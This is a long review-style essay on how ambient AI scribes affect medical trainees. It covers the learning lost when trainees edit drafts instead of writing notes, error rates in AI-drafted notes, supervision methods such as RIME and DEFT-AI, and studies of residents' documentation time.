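A likely explanation is that students learn about the diseases they compare rather than acquire a general habit of careful thinking. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that teaching general reasoning processes has had little or no effect on trainees' diagnostic performance, while teaching them about diseases looks more promising.

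The trials in the review by Deschênes and colleagues also had mixed results. In one, workshops based on videos of students' own examinations increased their use of semantic qualifiers overall, but not in their written notes, and did not make their diagnoses more accurate. In another, students who took a clinical reasoning curriculum scored 2.2 out of 3 for diagnostic reasoning in their admission notes, compared with 1.9 for students who hadn't yet taken it. Both trials tested extra teaching, so neither measured what students would lose if they stopped writing notes.

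### The objection that notes are clerical work

Many doctors regard documentation as "scut", hospital slang for menial tasks with little educational value. If they are right, trainees lose very little when a scribe writes the note. Notes in the United States also support billing, and billing rules have affected who writes them. Under federal guidelines from 1995, a physician could use only a few background sections of a student's note to support a bill. *Assessing medical student documentation using simulated charts in emergency medicine* (Hoonpongsimanont, Velarde and colleagues, 2018) reports that many physicians therefore saw student notes as an extra step and didn't let students document visits. *Improving Medical Student Inpatient Documentation Through Feedback Using a Note Assessment Tool* (Kim, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports that hospitals have since made more use of student notes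 for billing. Students therefore have more to write, though some of it serves to justify a charge.

Templates and copied text had also weakened the exercise well before ambient scribes. A template can enter "normal" for an examination that nobody performed. Checkbox menus tell a trainee which items to record, so she doesn't have to learn this, and text pasted from yesterday's note can carry over yesterday's mistakes. Bowker and colleagues raise these problems and add that pre-filled sections may let junior trainees skip thinking they don't know they need to do. The trainees they watched wrote by hand and then dictated, so they may have gained more from the work than a resident who clicks through a template. Schaye and colleagues scored notes from 2014 to 2017, which were written without AI, and nearly half fell short.

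This is a good argument against treating every existing note as valuable practice. It is weaker as an argument for automating the whole note. Chen, Leung and Bajra, in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, an editorial from June 2026, propose that a note has four aims:

1. To remind the writer of her reasoning, the important findings and what she did.
2. To tell colleagues what they need to know to continue the care.
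3. To provide a legal and administrative record, including for billing.
4. To inform patients, who can now often read their own notes.

Most of the clerical burden comes from the third aim. The first requires the writer to have reasoned about the case, and Chen and colleagues identify the assessment and plan as the place to record that reasoning. A residency program could accept that billing text is a clerical burden and still require trainees to write their own assessments. Bowker and colleagues would let only the most advanced trainees use scribes, but they accept that where notes mainly serve billing or regulation, reducing trainees' part in them could free time for more useful writing.

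Chen and colleagues also argue that AI differs from dictation, templates and copying because it can take over the thinking as well as the typing. This difference is greater for the assessment than for the history, where a checkbox menu already makes some of the trainee's choices for her. In the assessment, a template can supply the heading "differential diagnosis", but the trainee usually has to write the text under it, whereas a scribe may give her a finished paragraph.

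The four aims can conflict. Chen and colleagues want patients to be able to read the assessment, while IDEA and R-IDEA reward clinical vocabulary that many patients won't understand. A trainee might learn from writing both a clinical version and a plain one, since she has to understand a diagnosis to explain it plainly, but that would take more time.

Separating the assessment from the rest of the note also works better for senior residents than for beginners. A third-year resident who recognizes every drug on a patient's medication list loses little if software compiles it. But a medical student may discover that the patient has heart failure by copying out the list and looking up the unfamiliar names.

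## What changes when a trainee edits a draft

A trainee can turn a draft into an acceptable note without working out what is wrong with the patient. In an invented encounter, a 46-year-old baker tells a medical student that he has been short of breath for three months. "It's worst at night," he says. "I wake up wheezing." She asks about chest pain and swollen ankles, and he has had neither. He smoked for two years in his twenties. While she looks for her stethoscope, she asks whether he got away this summer. "Two weeks in Portugal," he says. "Slept right through, every night." She listens to his chest and mentions a faint wheeze on both sides. Before going to find the attending, she tells him that it sounds like asthma and that he may need an inhaler.

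If the student writes the note herself, she has to describe how the symptoms vary. They are worse at night, so she tries to recall when they are better. He slept well in Portugal, where he wasn't baking. Her assessment might read:

> A 46-year-old baker has had episodes of breathlessness and wheezing at night for three months, which cleared during two weeks away from work. The most likely diagnosis is asthma caused by flour dust. Asthma unrelated to work explains the improvement less well. Smoking-related lung disease is unlikely after only two years of smoking, and heart failure is unlikely without ankle swelling. The plan is to measure his peak flow (how fast he can breathe out) on working days and days off.

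A scribe might produce this draft instead:

> A 46-year-old baker presents with a three-month history of breathlessness, worse at night, with nocturnal wheeze. He denies chest pain and ankle swelling. He is a former smoker. Examination reveals faint bilateral wheeze. Assessment: asthma. Plan: consider inhaler.

Everything in the draft is accurate, but it omits the holiday, which sounded like small talk. Without that detail, a reader has little reason to suspect the flour. An inhaler would probably ease his symptoms, so the omission could go unnoticed while he kept breathing in the flour that caused the wheeze.

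| Mental step | If she writes the note | If she edits the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing facts | Has to decide whether the holiday belongs in the history | Can skip this, because the draft contains a plausible selection |
| Translating | Has to turn "I wake up wheezing" into "nocturnal wheeze" | Can skip this |
| Summarizing the problem | Has to say how the symptoms vary and what might explain it | Can skip this by accepting the first sentence |
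| Weighing diagnoses | Has to find evidence for and against each one | Can skip this, because "asthma" looks complete |
| Noticing gaps | May realize that she never asked about his days off | Can skip this, because no heading is empty |
| Checking the text | Rereads her own words | Has to compare the draft with her memory of the conversation |

A careful editor could still do all of this, and a student writing from scratch could forget about Portugal. But writing from scratch gives the student a reason to search her memory for it, while an editor has to find her own reason to do so.

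### Remembering what one has written

Research on the generation effect has traditionally used word pairs. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) tested 24 psychology students. Half of them saw a word and a first letter, such as "rapid" and "f", and said the synonym "fast". The others read both words aloud. On an immediate test, the students who had produced the second words recognized more of them and were more confident in their answers. In a later experiment with rhyming pairs, students again recognized more of the words they had produced, but they recognized the cue words no better than if they had read the whole pair.

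By analogy, a student who writes that the baker's wheeze cleared up away from work should remember that observation better, but not necessarily the rest of the history. The analogy is loose, because recognizing the word "fast" a few minutes later is very different from diagnosing the next patient with occupational asthma. The experiments on structured reflection also found no clear advantage to writing an analysis over studying an expert's.

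The generation effect is also modest. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies with an average effect size of 0.40, and larger effects for simple tasks such as completing word fragments. A later meta-analysis, summarized in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, found the advantage was about half as large when one group produced the items and another read them as when the same people did both. One explanation is that people who do both give more attention to the items they have to produce and less to the ones they only read. If so, a resident who writes some notes and edits others may remember the written cases better partly because they give the edited ones less attention.

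### Trusting the draft

Automation bias first attracted attention in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computerized aid that told them when to respond but missed a few events. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it missed, while students without an aid caught 97% of the same events. The gauges were accurate throughout, so students with the aid could have caught the missed events by looking at them.

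Lyell and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in medical students who prescribed drugs for simulated patients. When the prescribing software failed to warn them of a problem, they made more errors than when they had no software.

A fact missing from a draft is like an event missed by the flight aid. The trainee is worse off than the students in the simulator, though, because they had gauges to check and she has only her memory, unless the scribe keeps a transcript and she reads it. Her advantage over the students is that she led the conversation and may have views about it before the draft appears.

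Anchoring is a separate problem and doesn't depend on trusting a machine. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Both groups started from a number they knew was irrelevant and adjusted too little.

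Unlike a random number, most of a draft is usually right, so starting from it is partly sensible. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) offer a closer comparison. They studied patients with known heart failure who came to US veterans' emergency departments short of breath. Doctors tested about 13% of these patients overall for a clot in the lung, but were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test when the brief reason for the visit, recorded on arrival, mentioned heart failure. A few words in the record therefore seem to have influenced which diagnoses experienced doctors pursued, although patients whose entry mentioned heart failure may also have differed in other ways.

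Those doctors read someone else's words before they examined the patient, whereas the student reads the draft after she has seen the baker, and "asthma" was her own first guess. She said it to reassure him, but the scribe writes it in the draft as a finished assessment. Because the guess was hers, she could anchor on it even if she distrusted the software.

### Mental effort, lost and saved

Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) asked people to type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that this difference depended on whether people had reason to think the saving worked. If the same holds for patient interviews, a trainee who trusts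 the scribe to keep the details will be less able to notice what a draft omits.

Ordinary notes are a form of offloading too. Brosnahan (2025) recalls Plato's warning that writing gives only the appearance of wisdom in *Totalitarian Technics*, an essay on the philosophy of AI scribes. Few people now think that doctors should memorize their patients' histories instead of writing them down. Brosnahan objects that scribes take over attention as well as memory. The essay offers no measurements, but the table above illustrates the distinction. A student who writes "cleared during two weeks away from work" no longer has to remember it, but she first had to notice that it mattered.

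Cognitive load theory suggests that trainees could benefit from doing less. In this theory, people can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, and a task becomes hard to learn from when they must combine too many. Memorizing a foreign word for "cat" involves one new element. Solving an equation may involve a dozen for a beginner, who must consider them together, but only one for an expert who recognizes the whole pattern. Chen and colleagues, including John Sweller, who originated the theory, argue that producing one's own answers helps with simple material but can hinder learning when the material is complex.

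They cite experiments in which primary school pupils learned to read a bus timetable. In the first two, pupils who studied only solved examples did better than pupils who studied an example and then solved a problem themselves. A third experiment tested pupils a week later and found no benefit from solving problems.

A medical student writing a note has to consider symptoms, test results and several half-learned diseases at once. She also has to type, find the right headings and satisfy billing rules. If a scribe handled the clerical work, she would have more attention left for the baker's pattern of symptoms. By this argument, beginners would gain the most from a scribe, which contradicts the program directors' advice that interns should wait.

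But the theory separates the load that belongs to the material from the load that poor presentation adds. Typing and billing text are the second kind, so it makes sense to remove them. Deciding that the holiday matters is part of what the student is supposed to learn. The solved examples in these experiments were also correct and showed the steps, whereas the draft note about the baker gives a conclusion without the reasoning, and a beginner can't tell that something is missing. Checking the draft also adds work, because the student has to hold the conversation in mind while she reads. The theory is therefore a good argument for software that formats a trainee's note and a weaker one for software that writes her assessment, though neither argument rests on experiments with scribes.

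### What drafts get wrong

How much checking matters depends on how often drafts contain errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 drafts of notes from their own visits in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and details from the conversation that were inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One such draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

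The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed. A doctor who has forgotten what the patient said about a holiday will rate the draft as complete, so the true figure is probably higher than 18%.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared notes with transcripts instead. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, most of them in August 2026, and got 565 notes, because one product wrote two versions of each. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British general practitioners with actors as patients, 45 were US outpatient encounters from a research collection, and 40 were scripts written for the study. The count then went as follows:

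1. An AI model searched every note twelve times, usually for one particular type of error, and proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model rated their importance, which left 5,898.
3. Two AI models from different companies read the note and transcript and tried to refute each proposed error. A third model decided when they disagreed.
4. The 618 findings that survived became the census. Many describe the same mistake more than once, and Fox and colleagues estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

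At least one finding remained in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3%. The rate ranged from 21% to 42% across products. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and such access might have prevented some invented names and dates. Without those two types of error, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

The result depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and asked one of the models to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor one, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two physicians checked small samples without knowing what the models had decided. They upheld nearly all of the errors the models had kept, but also all 13 of the rejected errors they saw, which suggests that the count that left out rejected errors is too low. However, one physician accepted 29 of 30 proposed errors and the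 other accepted all 16, so they may have tended to agree with whatever the software had flagged.

Studies differ on whether scribes mostly omit facts or mostly invent them. In the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues review, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. In their own census, omissions were 23% of the findings, additions 29% and wrong statements 33%. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. The reviewing models confirmed 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. A reviewer can search the transcript to check whether a fact was invented, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. A strict reviewer might well have decided that the missing holiday in the baker's draft was not an error, since leaving a holiday out of a medical note is easy to defend. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to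 the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found.

Some of the errors could affect what a trainee learns. One scribe repeatedly left out the working diagnosis. In one case, a clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded the matching advice without the diagnosis. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, and all three recorded planned tests as already done. A student who uses such notes as models could learn that a plan needs no stated reason, or that the examination section should be filled in whether or not anyone examined the patient.

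The census can't show whether drafts are worse than the notes trainees write themselves, because it included no notes by clinicians. It also didn't measure how many of the errors a clinician would have caught before signing.

### What clinicians change

Clinicians leave most of a draft alone. In the Davis pilot, they changed a median of 9% of the words and filed 143 of 960 notes without any edits. Physicians varied widely, from one who changed an average of 1.9% of the words to another who changed 69.3%, so the amount of editing may depend as much on the doctor as on the draft.

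*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 changed passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses, with some passages counted in several categories. The researchers had no recordings, so they couldn't tell whether a clinician was correcting an error or adding something that nobody had said aloud.

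Some edits translate the patient's words into clinical terms. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* that drafts often use lay phrasing. The baker's draft might have said "wakes up wheezing", leaving the student to translate it. This may annoy a busy attending, but a student could benefit from the practice.

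In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the Irvine group also interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit. Several described adding symptoms that the patient had denied, because the draft had left them out. Others complained that drafts turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. One said the draft would present a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician explicitly called the test confirmatory. Restoring a missing negative or a lost "possibly" takes clinical reasoning, so editing can exercise some of the same skills as writing. But 27 of the 30 were attendings, and none were residents. A first-year student may not notice when a note about breathlessness lacks the negatives that an attending would know to include.

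A larger study from Irvine, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compared 62,811 draft sections with their final versions. It examined hedges, which are words such as "likely" and "may" that signal uncertainty. In the passages that clinicians reworded, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. These changes made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. The most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly", which occurred 71 times.

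These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear to be that clinicians find drafts overconfident. In sections with hedges, the reworded passages grew by about 55%, from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80. The number of hedges rose by about 49%, so the edited passages had slightly fewer hedges per word than the drafts. The list of hedges also included "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with diagnostic doubt. Clinicians also replaced "likely" with "possibly", which is better evidence because length can't explain it, though 71 cases is very few in a sample this large.

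Even if the preference for caution is real, it could have several causes. The clinicians interviewed at Irvine said they hedged partly for legal protection. A resident who changes "asthma" to "likely asthma" may have weighed other diagnoses, or may have learned that attendings like the word "likely".

### Whether trainees catch the errors

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg write in *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) that no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in drafts. They expect trainees to be worse at this than other clinicians, because trainees are still acquiring the knowledge needed to check a draft. They base this on the generation effect and automation bias rather than on any test of trainees with scribes.

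Human review can remove errors. *For the record*, a review of research on ambient voice tools, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. But a misheard word often looks wrong on the page, while the baker's draft reads well even with Portugal left out. The same review notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

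AI models also have trouble noticing what a note leaves out. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues summarize, models compared notes with transcripts to tell flawed notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A trainee could do much the same by writing down what she remembers before she opens the draft.

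Junior doctors seem to know that they have to check AI-generated notes. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, doctors who had seen such notes in a simulated ward round praised their detail but worried about misspelled drug names and other inaccuracies. One said, "You need to go back and review everything before it can be used." The study recorded their opinions and didn't test how many errors they could find.

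## What supervisors can see, and feedback from recordings

An attending reads a trainee's note partly to find out how the trainee thinks. *Electronic Health Records as an Educational Tool* (Habboush, Hoyt and Beidas, 2018) describes a patient who comes in with a headache. The resident asks routine questions about other symptoms and learns that she has lost weight without trying. If his assessment covers only the headache, the attending can infer that he recorded the weight loss without considering what it might mean. The attending can then ask him which diseases cause both, and check his later notes to see whether he has started connecting such findings.

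An attending can judge a resident's reasoning from a note only if the note reflects the resident's own thinking. Templates and copied text had already made that uncertain, and with an ambient scribe, the attending also has to consider that software may have written the assessment. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound, as Thampy, Willert and Ramani (2019) point out in *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*.

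### Reporter, interpreter, manager, educator

Many clinical teachers describe trainees' progress using the Reporter-Interpreter-Manager-Educator model (RIME), which Pangaro introduced in *A new vocabulary and other innovations for improving descriptive in-training evaluations* (1999). In Hofstra's *The RIME framework* (2022), he explains that a reporter can answer "what" questions about a patient, an interpreter "why" questions and a manager "how" questions. An educator also teaches the patient and recognizes the limits of her own knowledge. Habboush and colleagues match each role to sample text from a note. The same can be done for the baker with the wheeze:

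| Role | Question | Possible evidence in the baker's note |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | What is happening? | Wheezing at night for three months, which cleared during two weeks in Portugal |
| Interpreter | Why? | Flour dust is the likely cause, because he improved away from work |
| Manager | How do we find out, and what do we do? | Measure his peak flow on working days and days off |
| Educator | What do he and I need to learn? | Explained how flour can cause asthma; will look up the current guideline |

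The roles are cumulative, so a student with a brilliant theory about the baker would still fail if the team couldn't trust her account of his symptoms. A trainee can also be a manager for pneumonia but only a reporter for a disease she has rarely seen. Teachers therefore need to observe her with many kinds of patients.

Pangaro reports that teachers' RIME classifications over a 12-week internal medicine rotation had a reliability of 0.82, compared with about 0.75 for a standard national exam. Students who had not reached the stage of reporting reliably and moving toward interpretation by the end of the rotation were ten times as likely as other students to have problems during internship. But teachers based these classifications on everything they had observed, so the figures don't show how much the notes contributed.

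### When the draft may contain the reasoning

Pangaro suggests a quick test for reporters: asking an intern whether he trusts the subjective and objective parts of a student's note. If a scribe drafted the subjective part, the intern may trust it because the software summarized the conversation well. He can still learn something about the student, since the draft should contain only what came up in her interview, but he learns less about whether she can tell which of the patient's answers matter.

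A draft can also lead the attending to correct the wrong mistake. The student had asked the baker about time away but didn't recognize the answer as a clue. The baker's draft gave "asthma" as the assessment and left out Portugal, so an attending reading it might conclude that the student never asked, and teach her to ask.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If the attending joined the visit and mentioned flour dust while the scribe was recording, his reasoning could end up in the student's draft, and he might give her credit for it.

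The stored record of edits that Shafazand recommends would help with this. If the student had added the holiday to the draft herself, the attending would have good evidence that she saw its importance. Unedited text is harder to interpret because she may have agreed with it or not read it. A program that requires residents to reach a documentation milestone before using a scribe therefore needs some notes that it knows they wrote themselves.

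Knych and colleagues ask how trainees will become good managers and educators if AI takes over reporting and interpreting. The concern is reasonable because each role depends on the earlier ones, but it is a prediction rather than a finding.

### Asking the trainee

Supervisors can find out how a trainee reasons without relying on the note. Thampy and colleagues recommend watching her with patients, listening to her present cases, and using chart-stimulated recall, in which a teacher asks her to explain the assessment and plan in a patient's chart. Chart-stimulated recall can work even when a scribe drafted the note, because the trainee has to supply the reasons herself. If the attending asked why the baker didn't have heart failure, the student would have to cite the evidence from his ankles or admit that she hadn't considered the diagnosis.

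However, spoken presentations and written notes may test different abilities. In some exams, students question a patient, write up their reasoning and then present the case aloud. Thampy and colleagues report that scores on the three tasks correlate poorly, possibly because each task draws on different elements of reasoning. If so, supervisors who stopped reading trainees' own notes and relied on presentations could miss weaknesses that appear only in writing.

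Presentations are also easy to misjudge. *In Support of Meaningful Assessment and Feedback* (Torti, Humphrey Murto and colleagues, 2026) analyzed recordings of 53 case reviews between residents and attendings at a Canadian rheumatology clinic, counting the reasoning tasks in each, such as finding the likeliest diagnosis or judging the response to treatment. The reviews averaged about seven minutes, with an average of eight tasks for new patients and seven for follow-ups. Neither senior residents nor strong presentations consistently covered more tasks than junior residents or weak presentations. In the strong presentations, residents selected the tasks that mattered for that patient. An attending who listens mainly for completeness could therefore overrate a resident reading from a thorough draft.

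Attendings can also undermine presentations by reading the chart first. Habboush and colleagues warn that this may leave the trainee with little to present and the team with little to discuss. Scribes make reading ahead more tempting, because a full draft can be ready within seconds of the visit.

### What a recording adds

Recordings could give supervisors new evidence of how trainees interview patients. A note contains the patient's answers but usually not the questions, so an attending who wasn't in the room can't tell how the trainee got them. A transcript has both, in order. Most of what the experienced Dutch teachers looked for in students' interviews, such as following up an important remark or summarizing aloud, would appear in a transcript, though a student's despondent look would not.

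Software could also comment on the trainee's performance, as ChatGPT did in the trial where students questioned simulated patients. Shafazand proposes basing such feedback on validated rubrics, keeping it separate from grades, and having faculty test its quality before students receive it. Trainees may feel under surveillance, so Shafazand also recommends written consent and limits on how schools keep and use the recordings. *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education*, a review of AI-assisted discussions after practice scenarios, describes the evidence as preliminary and calls for studies that measure effects on reasoning and practice.

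### A trial of written feedback

In *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students* (2026), Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues tested a narrower use of scribes, turning teachers' spoken feedback into writing. Students remember few points from feedback they only hear, and busy teachers often write brief, vague comments. The researchers knew of no earlier study of scribes for this purpose.

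The trial took place in March and April 2025, during an interviewing workshop for first-year students at Yale. Each student spent 20 minutes taking a history from an actor while an instructor and three classmates watched. Students and instructors could pause the interview for advice, and 10 minutes of spoken feedback followed each interview. After the workshop, the instructor filled out a written feedback form for each student.

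The researchers randomly assigned six instructors to write the feedback without AI and seven to use Abridge, the health system's scribe. The second group ran Abridge on a phone throughout the session and used its transcript rather than its medical note. GPT-4o then summarized the feedback in the transcript, with instructions not to add any of its own, and the instructors edited the summary.

Two raters gave each piece of feedback up to five points, one for each of these elements:

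1. What the student did.
2. The context, such as which patient she interviewed.
3. How well she did overall.
4. What she did well or needed to improve.
5. How she did it well or could improve it.

| | Written without AI | AI summary before editing | AI summary after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students covered | 32 | 61 | 62 |
| Median score (0–5) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Median length in words | 45.5 | 344 | 312.5 |

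The edited summaries scored significantly higher than the feedback written without AI (p = 0.005). Instructors with the scribe completed feedback for 62 of 64 students, compared with 32 of 38 for instructors without it (p = 0.049).

A researcher checked 117 statements from eight unedited summaries against the transcripts. Eight statements misrepresented what had happened, and two described events that weren't in the transcript. The instructors corrected seven of the eight misrepresentations but left in both invented events, even though they had been in the room. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen.

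Instructors who used the scribe rated their workload higher on average than the others did (54.3 vs. 47.1) and the system's usability lower (49.7 vs. 58.8), but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few instructors, the confidence interval for workload ran from about 8 points lower with the scribe to 23 points higher, so the trial can't rule out a substantial increase. Talwalkar and colleagues attribute the poor ratings partly to having to copy text between three programs, which a finished product wouldn't require.

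The gain in quality is also less certain than it seems from the p-value. The raters weren't supposed to know which feedback involved AI, but they correctly identified 58 of the 62 edited summaries and all 32 of the others. The scale gives higher scores to feedback that includes certain elements, which favors longer text. The analysis treated each piece of feedback as independent, although only 13 people wrote or edited the whole set. One of the researchers represents Yale's health system on an Abridge advisory committee.

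More importantly, the researchers didn't ask students whether the feedback was useful or test whether the students' interviewing improved. A student might learn more from 45 words about one habit to change than from 300 words about everything. The instructors had also watched every interview, so the scribe gave them nothing new to observe. It helped preserve their observations but could not have made up for an instructor who said little.

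### Supervising a trainee who used AI

Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. They propose a method called DEFT-AI for supervising trainees who use AI. DEFT stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. *Enhancing the one-minute preceptor method for clinical teaching with a DEFT approach* (Savaria, Min and colleagues, 2022) bases DEFT on an older routine for brief teaching between patients. In that routine, the teacher gets the learner to commit to a diagnosis, asks for the evidence, teaches a general rule, praises what went well and corrects mistakes.

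Suppose a resident has seen a 74-year-old man who gets dizzy when he stands up. The draft's assessment is "Dizziness, likely dehydration. Encourage fluids."

In the diagnosis step, the attending asks how the resident reasoned through the case and what part the software played. "What did you think before you read the draft?" she asks. "Dehydration," he says. "He told me he hardly drinks, and dehydration was in the draft too." She asks whether he had mentioned dehydration to the patient. He had, so the scribe could have just recorded his own guess.

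She then asks what evidence doesn't fit. The resident says the man's mouth was moist and his blood tests were normal. She asks what else makes blood pressure fall on standing. He names bleeding and several drugs, then remembers that as the couple were leaving, the man's wife mentioned a new prostate tablet, which isn't in the draft.

She starts the feedback by asking him to assess himself. "I assumed the medication list was complete," he says. She agrees, and adds that he examined the patient well but didn't use what he found. She teaches him that some prostate drugs lower blood pressure when a patient stands, so he should ask about new medicines whenever an older patient becomes dizzy. She also has him present the next patient without opening the draft.

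Some of the standard DEFT-AI questions suit chatbots better than scribes. For example, the attending asks which prompts the trainee wrote and how she tested the answers, but a trainee using a scribe may not write any prompts. Asking what she thought before reading the scribe's draft is more useful, although the attending has to rely on her memory and honesty. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes that supervisors periodically examine logs of learners' AI use, which would provide a partial check.

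Attendings should also teach two styles of working with AI, according to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the proposal. For risky or uncertain work, the summary recommends the "centaur" style, in which the trainee divides the tasks with the software and keeps the critical decisions for herself. For well-defined, low-risk work, it recommends the "cyborg" style, in which she works back and forth with the software throughout. For notes, this would probably mean that a trainee writes the assessment herself but works with the software on the layout.

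The method takes time, and Knych and colleagues point out that attendings have to teach and assess these skills while still learning them. Raka and colleagues recommend DEFT-AI for discussions after simulated visits with planted errors, but they leave open whether such training would help trainees catch more errors.

### When the attending uses the scribe

Attendings also use scribes for their own visits while trainees watch. Knych and colleagues describe a student who spends much of the day sitting beside a physician who is typing. KevinMD's *How AI scribes can rescue clinical education from burnout* (2026) argues that explaining why one diagnosis is more likely than another is often the first thing an overloaded clinician stops doing. A physician who types less might be able to give those explanations again.

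Human scribes may give attendings more time to teach. Knych and colleagues cite an academic emergency department where residents reported more face-to-face teaching and a better educational experience when attendings had scribes. An AI scribe may free less of the attending's attention because someone has to edit its drafts, and a hospital could fill any time saved with more patients. Replacing human scribes would also remove a job in which many future doctors first see clinical work. At one medical school, a third of the students had worked as scribes.

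A scribe may also encourage attendings to reason aloud, since it can't record what they don't say. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, one attending expected to state assessments and plans "a bit more systematically", for the benefit of trainees and nurses as well as the software. Thampy and colleagues agree that learners benefit when experts voice their hypotheses as they form them. But attendings, like trainees, may not mention worrying possibilities in front of the patient, and would then need to tell the trainee about them outside the room.

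Attendings may also overestimate how much a scribe will help their trainees. ICENet's *The Listening Machine* (2026) points out that an attending may regard the note as a task to finish, while a learner uses it to work out what she thinks. Trainees also pick up habits by watching their attendings. A student who sees her attending sign drafts after a glance may assume that this is normal practice. If he instead notices that the draft has "asthma" where he said "possibly asthma", and explains why he is restoring "possibly", she learns about both the diagnosis and the software.

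## How scribes change residents' time and workload

Residents write so many notes that they could gain more from a scribe than most doctors. Three studies report how residents' workload changed with scribes. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, covered five US academic health systems, but only a small minority of its clinicians were residents. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes on Trainee Documentation Burden* (Wright, Kanaparthy and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot at Yale. *The Impact of Ambient AI on Resident Documentation and Well-Being* (Anderson and Koran-Scholl, 2026) followed residents at two family medicine programs in Florida.

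| | Five health systems | Yale | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with a scribe | 37 | 47, of whom 43 used it | 15 |
| Compared with | Their own earlier records and 633 residents without a scribe | Their own earlier records and survey answers | Their own earlier records and survey answers |
| Documentation time | 94.4 fewer minutes per 8 scheduled patient hours (95% CI 67.3 to 121.6) | 0.4 more minutes per note, not significant | 3.09 fewer minutes per patient |
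| Other results | 2.56 more visits per week | Task load fell from 56.3 to 43.3 | No significant change in total EHR time; better well-being scores |

The first documentation figure is by far the most striking, and it is also the one that needs the most care.

### The 94-minute figure

Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians who saw outpatients, 1,809 of whom received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. They subtracted the change in EHR use among clinicians without a scribe from the change among adopters, a method called difference-in-differences. Overall, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer in the EHR per eight scheduled patient hours. Attendings saved 13.3 minutes of documentation, and residents saved 94.4.

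Overall, scribes reduced clinicians' documentation time by 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments, so a doctor who sees 16 patients in that time saves about one minute on each. Shroff (2026) gives the wrong unit in the headline *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes per encounter*.

For residents, eight scheduled hours could represent a week or more of clinic rather than one working day, because those in the study saw only about nine outpatients a week. If those visits filled two four-hour clinics, the saving would be about an hour and a half per week, or ten minutes per patient. If they fitted into one, it would be half as much. The measure can also be distorted for people with few clinics. Before adoption, the 37 residents spent 14 hours in the EHR for every eight scheduled hours, and some of that time may have come from days when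 they were working on a ward instead of in clinic. A change of rotation could then alter the figure even if residents wrote their clinic notes the same way.

Raka and colleagues write that residents saved nearly seven times as much time as the average adopter, but they compare residents' savings in documentation time with the average adopter's savings in total EHR time. Using documentation time for both groups gives a ratio of about six.

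A bigger problem is that the residents who got scribes differed from those who didn't. At four of the five institutions, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and some institutions also restricted who was eligible. Only 37 of the 670 residents in the study got one. Before that, they spent more time on documentation than the other residents, at 6.19 hours per eight scheduled hours compared with 4.96. Afterwards the two groups were about level, at 4.94 and 4.90 hours.

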